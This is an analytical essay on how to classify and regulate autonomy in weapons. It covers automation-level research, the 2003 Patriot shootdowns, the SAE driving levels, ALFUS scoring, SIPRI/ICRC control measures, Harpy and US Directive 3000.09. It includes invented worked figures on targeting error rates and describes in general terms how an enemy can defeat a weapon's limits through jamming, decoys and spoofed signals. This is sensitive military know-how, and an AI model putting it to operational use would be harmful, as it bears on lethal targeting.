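Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the experiments used anyone else, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four results for routine performance were −0.82, 0, 0 and +1. Only one of the four experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning take this as a sign that the lumberjack effect is limited to simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. A fairer conclusion would be that hardly anyone had tested the effect on experts by 2014. A zero in these data means only that an experiment found no significant difference, which can easily happen with few participants.

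In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalyse four studies from nuclear control-room simulators. In the oldest, from 1998, it was hard to establish how automated the work was, even before considering performance. Three experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check this by counting what the plant's automatic controllers, protections and programs had done and how often operators had stepped in for them. They could justify almost any classification of the six scenarios, depending on whether they counted the number of actions or their duration, included manual work, and treated the types of device together or separately. If specialists with full records can't agree on a level of automation for a reactor, diplomats are unlikely to agree on one for an air-defence network.

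In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators who weren't used to this much automation helped when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track, using test scores, videos, interviews and the judgment of an expert who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

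The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much a computer helped operators follow written procedures. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance when something failed. This was a weak test because most participants were engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the system.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) based their main argument in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* on the second experiment, which was better. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures at four levels of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. Neither their workload nor their performance after a failure changed measurably. However, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties at higher levels, which does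 fit the lumberjack effect.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment wasn't a proper test. Their best point is that the simulated fault was a valve in the plant that wouldn't close, while the computer that guided the operators kept working. Good computer guidance should help with a broken valve, so it isn't surprising that more of it did no harm. They also object to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings mattered at a given moment. Someone can know that a valve's state matters and still not know whether it's open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference, and it didn't measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the failure.

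These objections seem right, and they leave the question about experts open, as Wickens and colleagues themselves say. A later experiment on emergency procedures in nuclear plants makes the trade-off harder to dismiss. Tao (2021) found that highly automated procedures improved operators' performance and reduced their workload but lowered their situation awareness.

Better displays are an obvious remedy and seem to work in some cases. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that show what the automation is doing, and found the expected benefits when the automation ran individual components of a plant. A third experiment did not repeat the result for automation that took over the steps of a procedure. Weapons that choose and carry out a sequence of actions are more like the second kind of automation, so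 requiring transparent displays may achieve less for them than expected.

### Are levels the right tool?

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to this question. It opened with a critique by David Kaber, who had developed the taxonomy of four roles with Endsley. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms Kaber discussed: that designers should not use some of the levels, and that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome or address the right design question.

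Kaber nevertheless wanted to repair the approach. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he explained that a useful level would come with a detailed description of how people respond to it, including their performance, workload and awareness, both in normal operation and when something goes wrong. He used the scale for automated cars as an example. In his version, a driver at level 3 has more to do than in the official one, particularly in navigating, monitoring the surroundings and intervening.

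Jamieson and Skraaning replied that finer levels wouldn't help if the concept itself was at fault. They noted that a researcher had warned in 1985 that the performance data such predictions need would probably never exist. They also reported that several airlines had written policies around a simple hierarchy of cockpit automation levels, then dropped it because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that don't form a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone there found levels useful, and nobody did.

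According to Kaber's summary, Endsley argued that levels are useful but that designers need a broader model that also includes the interface and how people interact with the machine. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, thought the existing model could answer some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified parts of it and elaborated others.

Johnson and colleagues instead proposed co-active design, a method in which engineers examine how the person and the machine depend on each other in each part of the work, and decide on that basis what to automate. For a target-recommendation system, engineers would ask what an officer needs from the software to reject a bad proposal, such as the original images, the reasons for the match and enough time to look at both. Naikar, another contributor, argued that safety in changing conditions can depend on who else could do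 a task, whereas levels describe only who does it. This applies to the power to stop or redirect a machine, which people must have even though they may hardly ever use it.

Jamieson and Skraaning are right that a level doesn't predict how well a particular crew will perform, such as how many bad launches operators at level 6 will stop. But the airlines' experience is evidence against assigning a single level to a whole cockpit, and hardly against assigning one to a single function at a single moment. A law needs to distinguish a weapon that waits for approval from one that doesn't, and the old scale does this. A regulator can also use the scale to decide what to test. If the weapon needs approval, the test is whether people reject wrong proposals, and if people have a veto, it is whether they can use it in time. In the special issue, Sheridan doubted that dividing work between people and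 machines could become a science, and expected it to remain mostly a matter of experience, art and trial and error. In practice, this means testing the actual crew with the actual machine.

### Approving what the machine proposes

When software recommends targets, the officer's approval is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens this safeguard. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems the machine didn't flag (errors of omission). An officer who sees only the software's list, for example, may miss a school next to the target if the software doesn't mention it.

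Some evidence supports leaving the last step to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) compared manual control of a weapon-release task with two degrees of automation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the study recommends that they keep control over the release. This suggests that having a decision to make keeps people alert. But the pilot is there to refuse to attack a target that the computer has wrongly identified, and response time is a poor guide to whether a pilot would do so.

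Approval rates can't settle the matter either. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A careful officer who catches 8 of the errors approves 92 proposals, and a biased one who catches only 2 approves 98. If the software improves and only 2 of its 100 proposals are wrong, a careful officer who catches both also approves 98. An approval rate of 98% could mean that 8 wrong strikes go ahead, or that none do. To tell the two officers apart, an inspector would have to know which proposals were wrong. One way is to plant false proposals in an exercise and count how many each officer rejects.

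There is much more data on people who supervise automation in cars, though each decision has lower stakes and the driver can usually see the road. The findings still vary. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found unsuitable levels of mental workload in partly automated cars, while others found roughly the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

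Kaber describes a longer-term problem with drivers who let the car deal with minor hazards but must still take over, at a moment's notice, in the worst ones. They get less practice, and the arrangement becomes dangerous if their skills fade faster than engineers can automate the remaining hazards. A military crew could lose its skills in the same way if it handles only the rare targets that the software can't classify. Testing the crew only when the system is new would miss this decline, so the crew would need regular retesting.

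### Two aircraft over Iraq

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery was not in automatic mode, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the display showed a symbol for such a missile heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, got no reply, and fired.

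The British board of inquiry found several causes, most of which predated that minute. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types found around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and covered little about threats specific to Iraq or how to spot false alarms. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board described the battery as operating autonomously, meaning that the soldiers were working apart from their headquarters. Someone who knew the word only from debates on weapons could easily take it to mean that the computer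 had fired by itself.

On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile. In Paul Scharre's account, an officer who saw an apparent ballistic missile ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, but did not order it to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

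The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, concluded that the system's operating rules, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions. Patriot's largely automatic operation made sense against a heavy missile attack, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the computer misclassified just one sortie in 4,000 as a missile, it would produce about ten false alarms, so an alarm would be about as likely to be false as true.

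On the ten-level scale, the first battery was at level 5 (approval) and the second at level 6 (veto) at best. A policymaker who knew only this would have expected the first to be safer. A rule against relying on a veto alone would have applied only to the second battery. To recognize the danger to the Tornado, the policymaker would have had to ask how broad the criteria were, what the crew had learned about false alarms, and what the crew could check the symbol against in a minute. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. To protect the Tornado, that would have had to include giving them a source of information other than the computer that had made the mistake.

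## Can limits on place, time and task keep a machine under control?

Some taxonomies rate a machine together with the conditions in which people use it, because its level of automation doesn't cover facts such as how crowded the sky is around a Patriot battery. If those conditions are narrow enough, people may be able to foresee what the machine will do even when they can't intervene. The best-known taxonomy of this kind is for cars.

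### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, usually known as J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels. SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, issued the first version in 2014, and the April 2021 edition is still current. The levels cover the moment-to-moment work of driving but not the choice of destination, which people make at every level.

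| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over after a failure | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one of the two, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who must be ready to drive when asked | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
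| 5 | System | System | System | Any road conditions a human driver could manage |

Each step up the scale changes something different. Up to level 2, the system takes over more of the steering and speed control, but the driver still has to watch the road. At level 3 the system watches the road too, so the user may do something else but must take over on request. Handovers of this kind often go badly in experiments on automation. At level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 differs from level 4 only in having no operating limits.

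SAE calls these limits the operational design domain. A domain might be motorways in dry weather, or one city at any hour except in heavy snow. The level of automation doesn't depend on the size of the domain. A shuttle that circles a university campus at walking pace with nobody ready to take over is at level 4. A car that can handle motorways and city traffic under a driver's supervision is at level 2, though it may be far more capable than the shuttle. Its manufacturer could even sell the same software at two levels, by designing one version for a supervising driver and the other to work without one.

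A level therefore describes a division of responsibilities. SAE defines the roles by what the design expects people to do, not by what they actually do. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. This helps a court decide who should have been watching, but it is not evidence that anyone was. The system can also behave differently from its design, and *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* warns that its behaviour may be above or below the stated level. A level also doesn't settle who is liable for a crash. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition, aims to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", so lawmakers have to attach the legal duties themselves.

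J3016 leaves out automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role. This exclusion makes sense for cars, but a taxonomy of weapons couldn't copy it, because a system that shoots down a rocket approaching a tank and homing software that steers a drone through its last few seconds also act only for a moment.

Vehicle regulators now use a boundary similar to the one between levels 2 and 3. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). J3016 uses "automated driving system" for levels 3 to 5, and the regulation's January 2026 draft similarly described such a system as one that performs all the tactical and operational functions of driving while active. UN News' *New global rules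 clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the systems "fully autonomous", which a reader of J3016 could easily mistake for level 5.

To win approval, however, a manufacturer has to show that its system is safe, and the system's level of automation is not evidence of that. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful person. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that fixed tests with pass marks play a smaller part in showing this than the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service and its safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. The regulators thus assess how well the system performs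 separately from who has which role, and a weapon would need both assessments too.

### One robot, two missions

J3016 records that a system has operating limits but doesn't grade how demanding they are. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, tried to grade that difficulty for all kinds of robots. They wrote for NIST, the US standards institute, and drew on 17 workshops with government laboratories, military users and contractors. The group started with levels of autonomy but renamed its central concept "contextual autonomous capability". Its example of a washing machine shows why: the machine needs no help during a wash, but hardly anyone would call it highly autonomous, because its task and surroundings are so simple.

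ALFUS rates a robot on three axes:

- Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks, the coordination they need and how much the robot must plan as it goes.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles and traffic, as well as jamming, decoys and enemy fire.
- Human independence covers how much of the mission people spend intervening, how much of the plan they make in advance, and how detailed their orders are, from assigning a whole mission down to moving a single motor.

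Huang and colleagues propose a general measure of the environment, which divides the number of choices open to the robot by the number that would work. In the middle of a flat field, every direction works and the ratio is 1. If only two of ten directions work, it is 5, and if none does, it is infinite. But the ratio can be 1 both on a railway and in a tunnel through rubble, so they also grade how hard each choice is to carry out.

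Suppose an army uses the same tracked robot for two missions. On the first, it carries supplies along a fixed route inside a base, and people intervene for two minutes per hour. On the second, it searches a ruined town for wounded soldiers with the enemy nearby, and an operator approves its decisions and spends half the time working with it. The scores below are rough judgments on the framework's 0-to-10 scale.

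| | Deliveries in the base | Search of the town |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | 2 | 5 |
| Environmental complexity | 1 | 7 |
| Human independence | 9 | 4 |
| Average with equal weights | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Average if independence counts double | 5.25 | 5.0 |

The robot seems more autonomous in the town if the weights are equal, and more autonomous in the base if independence counts double. Neither weighting is wrong. The first suits someone who wants to know how capable the robot is, and the second suits someone who worries about how little involvement people have.

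The workshops didn't settle the weights. In an illustration of their software tool, Huang and colleagues combine a score of 6, weighted 1, with a score of 8, weighted 1.2, and divide the sum by two to get 7.8. By the same method, a robot with two perfect scores of 10 would get 11. They list as an open question whether the weights should add up to a fixed number.

The participants had other reasons to distrust a single score. The mission and environment axes overlap, because a wall in the robot's path could count towards either. Some measures, such as the operator's mental workload, had no agreed scale. An average can also hide a fatal weakness. A robot that perceives its surroundings badly can't carry out clever tactics, so the lower of its scores for perception and tactics would be a better guide. The participants also questioned whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot if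 neither needs help. Huang and colleagues report a general consensus that a single number is too simple.

The three separate scores are more useful than their sum for judging control. Huang and colleagues ask whether a system that scores 5 on every axis is comparable to one that scores 2 for mission, 5 for environment and 8 for independence, since both add up to 15. They aren't comparable in terms of control, because the second system operates much more independently of people in equally difficult surroundings.

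ALFUS also links risk to the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine can do. If tests show that a robot can operate alone in environments that score up to 3, sending it into a town that scores 7 leaves a gap of 4. The army can close the gap by having an operator intervene more, or avoid it by choosing an easier environment. A regulator could set a rule that allows machines high independence only in environments below a stated score. But the regulator would first need an agreed way to score environments, and many of the framework's scales were still "to be defined".

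### Three kinds of control measure

Instead of scoring machines, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, list what people can do to keep a weapon under control. They wrote this report jointly for SIPRI and the ICRC. Their starting point is that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so the person who activates it doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Control measures should give that person reasonable certainty about the effects and keep human judgment in decisions to use force. They fall into three groups:

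- Limits on the weapon restrict its target types, its area and duration of operation, and its effects. They also include fail-safe mechanisms, which might make it return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its area.
- Limits on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart, for example through exclusion zones, barriers and warnings, or by using it only where there are no civilians.
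- Human-machine interaction lets people supervise the weapon, override it or switch it off.

Limits on the weapon can work without a radio link. The UN text on autonomous weapons also deals with limits on targets, duration and area. The main weakness of limits on the weapon is that a person or object can gain legal protection without any change in the sensor data. A soldier who surrenders gives off as much heat as before, and a lorry weighs the same whether it carries shells or flour. Boulanin and colleagues therefore think that weapons aimed at people probably need human supervision in all circumstances.

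Landmines show how limits on the environment can fail. Armies fenced off minefields and put up warning signs, but these didn't protect civilians well enough, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Exclusion zones are easier to enforce at sea or in the air, where radar and radio can reach approaching ships and aircraft, than in a town where people live.

Supervision requires people as well as technology. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke under which a team needs one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. One armed drone with a single payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. A commander who launches weapons in large numbers to save personnel is unlikely to provide that many. The supervisors must also have real influence. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if people rubber-stamp a machine's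 targets, the weapon is in effect autonomous, whatever its design. Under J3016, by contrast, the weapon would keep the label that matches the role people were supposed to have.

In 2019, experts at a workshop held by the two organisations applied the measures to fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They found no combination that suits every case. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most situations need all three kinds of measure, and that where one is weak the others must be stronger. They accept that a weapon used only against objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other limits reliably keep protected people and objects out of danger.

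Their claim that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision is too sweeping, since they count landmines as autonomous weapons and say that nobody can supervise them. The claim also doesn't fit the original Harpy, which Boulanin had described three years earlier as completely autonomous after launch. They do say that people can follow some loitering munitions through separate surveillance systems, but someone watching a weapon can't stop it if it can't receive orders.

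### What a commander can still decide about Harpy

The ten-level scale gives the original Harpy a 10 no matter how its commander uses it. Yet before launch the commander can decide, as far as the weapon's design allows:

- which area it searches
- when it starts and how long it searches
- which radar signals count as a target
- how many of the weapons to launch
- what it does if it finds nothing, such as destroying itself over empty ground
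- whether to use it at all in a place with civilian radars, or with people living near the enemy's

Suppose the main worry is that Harpy will attack a radar that isn't the enemy's, such as one on a merchant ship or at a civilian airport. The expected number of such radars that could trigger it is roughly

p × A × (d + aT)

Here A is the area in square kilometres and T is the duration in hours. The density d is the number of these other radars per square kilometre at the start, a is the number per square kilometre that arrive or switch on each hour, and p is the share of these radars that match the target profile. In the table, d is 0.02 and a is 0.01. All the figures are invented and aren't Harpy's real specifications.

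| Commander's choice | Area (km²) | Duration (hours) | Share matching the profile | Expected wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limits | 25 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.0125 |
| Larger area | 400 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Longer duration | 25 | 4 | 2% | 0.03 |
| Broader profile | 25 | 0.5 | 30% | 0.19 |
| All three loosened | 400 | 4 | 30% | 7.2 |

With tight limits, there is only about one chance in 80 that the area contains a radar Harpy could attack by mistake. With all three loosened, it probably contains several, and the commander can't know which radar the weapon will attack. The three changes multiply the expected number of wrong matches by 16, 2.4 and 15 separately, and by 576 together, so a rule based on each limit separately could fail to account for the danger of a combination. A commander can also trade one limit for another. For example, a commander who needs a four-hour search could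 bring the expected number of wrong matches back down to 0.0125 by cutting the area to about 10 square kilometres.

The formula doesn't account for the people near a radar. An enemy radar on the roof of a block of flats matches the profile, and Harpy searches for radio emissions, which don't reveal who lives downstairs. Narrowing the profile doesn't protect those residents. The commander has to protect them by choosing where to use the weapon, for instance only over open sea or empty desert, and needs recent knowledge of what is there. A small area that nobody has checked may be more dangerous than a large one that reconnaissance aircraft have just searched.

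Duration also matters because there is a duty to call off an unlawful attack, and nobody can call off the original Harpy after launch. If its search is limited to half an hour, a commander who learns of a mistake goes at most half an hour, plus the flight to the area, without being able to stop it. A four-hour limit could leave the commander waiting through most of the day's fighting for the weapon to find something to attack.

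Tight limits therefore give the commander real but restricted control over Harpy. The commander sets the goal and can know roughly what will happen, but cannot stop it. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, would call most of this indirect control, because it depends on trust in how the system will perform.

### When the enemy changes the conditions

Harpy resembles a level 4 car under J3016's logic, because it does the whole task within limits and nobody stands by to take over. This suggests regulating such weapons the way the UN now regulates cars, by having manufacturers state the operating limits and prove that the system is safe within them. The comparison is useful up to a point, because manufacturers and armed forces would have to specify conditions that they might otherwise leave vague.

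But an enemy, unlike the rain that can confuse a car, has good reason to push a weapon outside the conditions it was built for. Boulanin and colleagues warn that an adversary may jam the communication link and make supervision impossible. A commander who accepts a large search area because an operator will be watching could then be left with the large area and no operator. It would be safer to set the other limits as though the link will fail.

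Decoys weaken the target profile in a similar way. Narrowing the profile protects civilian radars that happen to resemble military ones, but an enemy would build a decoy transmitter to match the narrow profile too. If the enemy puts the decoy on a school, the weapon may attack the school however carefully its designers chose the profile. Using the school this way would be unlawful, but the attacker would still have to take precautions to protect the children inside.

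The enemy can also make the weapon more dangerous to others by switching off its own radars. Suppose three enemy radars are transmitting in the area, along with one civilian radar that matches the profile. If Harpy is equally likely to choose any of them, the chance of a wrong strike is one in four. If the enemy crews then switch off their radars, the civilian one is the only target left, even though the commander's settings have not changed.

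Evidence of safety is also harder to get for weapons than for cars. A car manufacturer can monitor its cars for years on roads that change slowly, and correct the software as it learns. An army may have few engagements to learn from, and the next enemy will have studied them too. Boulanin and colleagues set conditions for safe use that a battlefield seldom meets for long. They conclude that with the technology of 2020, armed forces could safely use autonomous weapons without direct supervision only in predictable or controllable places, and only in situations that are unambiguous or leave the enemy no chance to use decoys and deception.

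A flying munition that reaches its operating limits can't pull over as a car can. It can turn back or destroy itself, but only if it detects that it has left its area. If it navigates by satellite and the enemy falsifies the signals, it may keep searching the wrong area without triggering its fail-safe. A time limit is probably the hardest for an enemy to defeat, because a timer inside the weapon needs neither a radio link nor accurate signals from outside.

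## Is the human in, on or out of the loop?

Public debate about autonomous weapons has mostly been about whether a person must approve an attack, can only stop it, or can do neither. These arrangements are usually called having a human in, on or out of the loop. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch used these terms to sort weapons in 2012, and on 19 November of that year it called for a ban on "killer robots". Two days later the US Department of Defense issued the first American policy on autonomy in weapons, which turned a similar distinction into official categories.

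In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) define the terms by what the machine does between human inputs. With a person in the loop, the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits. With a person on the loop, it carries on by itself while the person monitors it and can intervene if it fails. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene.

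The scheme is cruder than Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. Levels 7 to 10 all count as out of the loop if nobody can intervene, whatever people learn afterwards. But it does cover an arrangement that the ten levels miss, where a weapon launches without permission but a person on the loop can still abort it in flight.

### Who selected the target?

The latest known text of the American policy, Directive 3000.09, is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The table matches the directive's categories with the human's position in, on or out of the loop.

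| Human is | Category in the directive | Definition, in short | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Its developers intend it to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Patriot in approval mode |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | It can select and attack targets by itself, but operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | Patriot in automatic mode |
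| Out of the loop | Autonomous, without supervision | Once someone activates it, it can select and attack targets by itself | Original Harpy |

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, matches the first two rows in the same way but calls the fit rough. One reason is that the directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so it has only two categories.

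A bigger difference is that the directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target, not by who can stop the weapon. A "fire and forget" missile that locks on to a ship after launch counts as semi-autonomous even if nobody can recall it, provided the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that its sensor will find only the ship they chose. In Scharre and Horowitz's terms, the crew is out of the loop once the missile is in the air.

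An operator may select a group instead of a single target, but it has to be a discrete group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not a model of tank. This rule makes the original Harpy autonomous, because its crew chooses an area and a type of radar but not a particular radar.

The two definitions also use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if someone intends it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone whose software could select and attack targets by itself, but whose users have orders never to let it do so, arguably meets both definitions.

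### Who has to approve the weapon?

Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces put it into use, it needs approval again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research. Among other things, the officials have to verify that:

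- the people who command and use the weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its attacks
- the weapon completes attacks within a time and area that match their intentions, and otherwise breaks off or gets further input from an operator
- testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour
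- lawyers have reviewed it.

The approval no longer covers the weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the expected countermeasures, change substantially. The American procedure therefore already examines the operating limits that the loop categories leave out, but only for weapons that undergo review.

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
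- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them.

These weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The directive excludes some things entirely, including mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and autonomous systems that aren't weapons. Target-recommendation software probably belongs in the last group when it is separate from any weapon. The same function inside a weapon would be covered, because the directive lists cueing targets to operators among the tasks of semi-autonomous weapons.

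In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has required the department to report any such waiver within 30 days, with the reasons for it and its expected duration.

### What changed in 2023, and what is in force now

The 2023 revision made the directive longer but not much stricter. Breaking Defense (2023), a defence news site, reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained paragraphs on ethical principles, a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review, and a working group to support the reviewers. A Department of Defense official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

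The revised text kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The think tank CNAS (2023) noted in an annotated copy that changing it would have been very significant, because the phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also pointed out that "will" had replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had not meant to change anything by replacing the word.

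According to Just Security, the US government told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the surroundings. This is fair, since a commander who sends Harpy over an empty sea needs less involvement afterwards than one who sends it over a city. But the vagueness also makes it very hard for an outsider to show that the department has broken its own rule, particularly as the department has, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed.

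The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, required the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. There was no news of an update by early December 2026, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

The memorandum calls for AI that is "steerable" and "controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct the system. Together, these cover all four powers of control except choosing the action, so the memorandum gives little reason to expect a rule that people must select every target.

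Congress may set its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would write the review process into law and specify some of what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, end an attack and take manual control through fail-safes, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

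### The mine and the toaster

Scharre and Horowitz argue that the human's place in the loop is only one of three things people mean when they call a machine autonomous. The other two are the machine's complexity and the function it performs. The three are independent, so you can't infer one with certainty from another. In terms of complexity, a toaster is "automatic", a programmable thermostat that follows rules is "automated", and some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn, such as a robot that taught itself to walk.

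Their example is a landmine and a toaster. Both work by a very simple mechanical switch, and both leave people out of the loop once someone has set them. Yet the toaster browns bread and the mine kills whoever steps on it. Since the loop and the complexity are the same, the difference in risk has to come from the function. (Most toasters have a lever that releases the bread early, which strictly puts the cook on the loop. But a toaster without one would still only burn the toast.)

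Complexity isn't a reliable guide to risk either. Suppose an engineer replaced the mine's pressure switch with sensors and software that set the mine off only under tanks. People would still be out of the loop and the mine's function would still be to kill, but a farmer crossing the field would be much safer if the software worked.

*Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre, 2015) concludes that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term. No machine performs every possible military task, and even a weapon out of radio contact works within limits people have set. The useful question is which functions a weapon performs alone.

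The three dimensions still leave out where people use the machine. Two identical mines score the same on all of them, even if one lies in a fenced military zone and the other on the path to a school. Anyone using the scheme to judge risk therefore has to add the operating limits.

Horowitz later became the Pentagon official in charge of updating the directive. Its final text reflects the emphasis on functions. Under it, a semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, rank selected targets, time its shots and steer itself, as long as an operator selects what it attacks.

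### A drone that loses its target

Under that rule, the small attack drone with homing software seems to be semi-autonomous and to need no senior review, because if the radio fails after the pilot has marked a lorry, the software only homes in on a target that the pilot selected.

But this assumes that the software follows what the pilot chose. The pilot chose a particular lorry, whereas the software steers towards whatever matches a pattern from the camera image. If smoke hides the lorry for three seconds and several similar ones are in view when it clears, what the drone does next, and therefore which category it belongs to, depends on how its developers programmed it.

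| What the drone does after losing the lorry | Who selected what it hits | Category under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks off and crashes in an empty field | Nothing to select | Semi-autonomous |
| Searches for the same lorry and finds it | The pilot | Semi-autonomous |
| Searches for the same lorry but mistakes another for it | Nobody intended this target | Semi-autonomous, with an "unintended engagement" |
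| Attacks another lorry in a convoy that the pilot had selected as a group | The pilot selected the group, the software the lorry | Semi-autonomous |
| Attacks any lorry it can find | The software | Autonomous |

The third and fifth rows can look the same from the ground, since in both a drone hits a lorry that nobody marked. The directive distinguishes them by what the developers intended. This helps to establish responsibility, because in one case engineers have a fault to fix and in the other somebody decided to let the machine select the target. But it also gives manufacturers an incentive to count the results of loose matching as errors when such matching is close to a way of selecting targets.

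Some invented figures illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose the software loses the marked vehicle in 100 out of 1,000 attacks. With strict matching, it finds the right vehicle again 50 times, attacks a wrong one twice and gives up 48 times. With loose matching, it finds the right one 70 times, attacks a wrong one 25 times and gives up 5 times. Loose matching adds 20 strikes on the right vehicle and 23 on vehicles that no pilot chose. The drone is semi-autonomous under both settings, so a reviewer who knew only its category would not see this difference.

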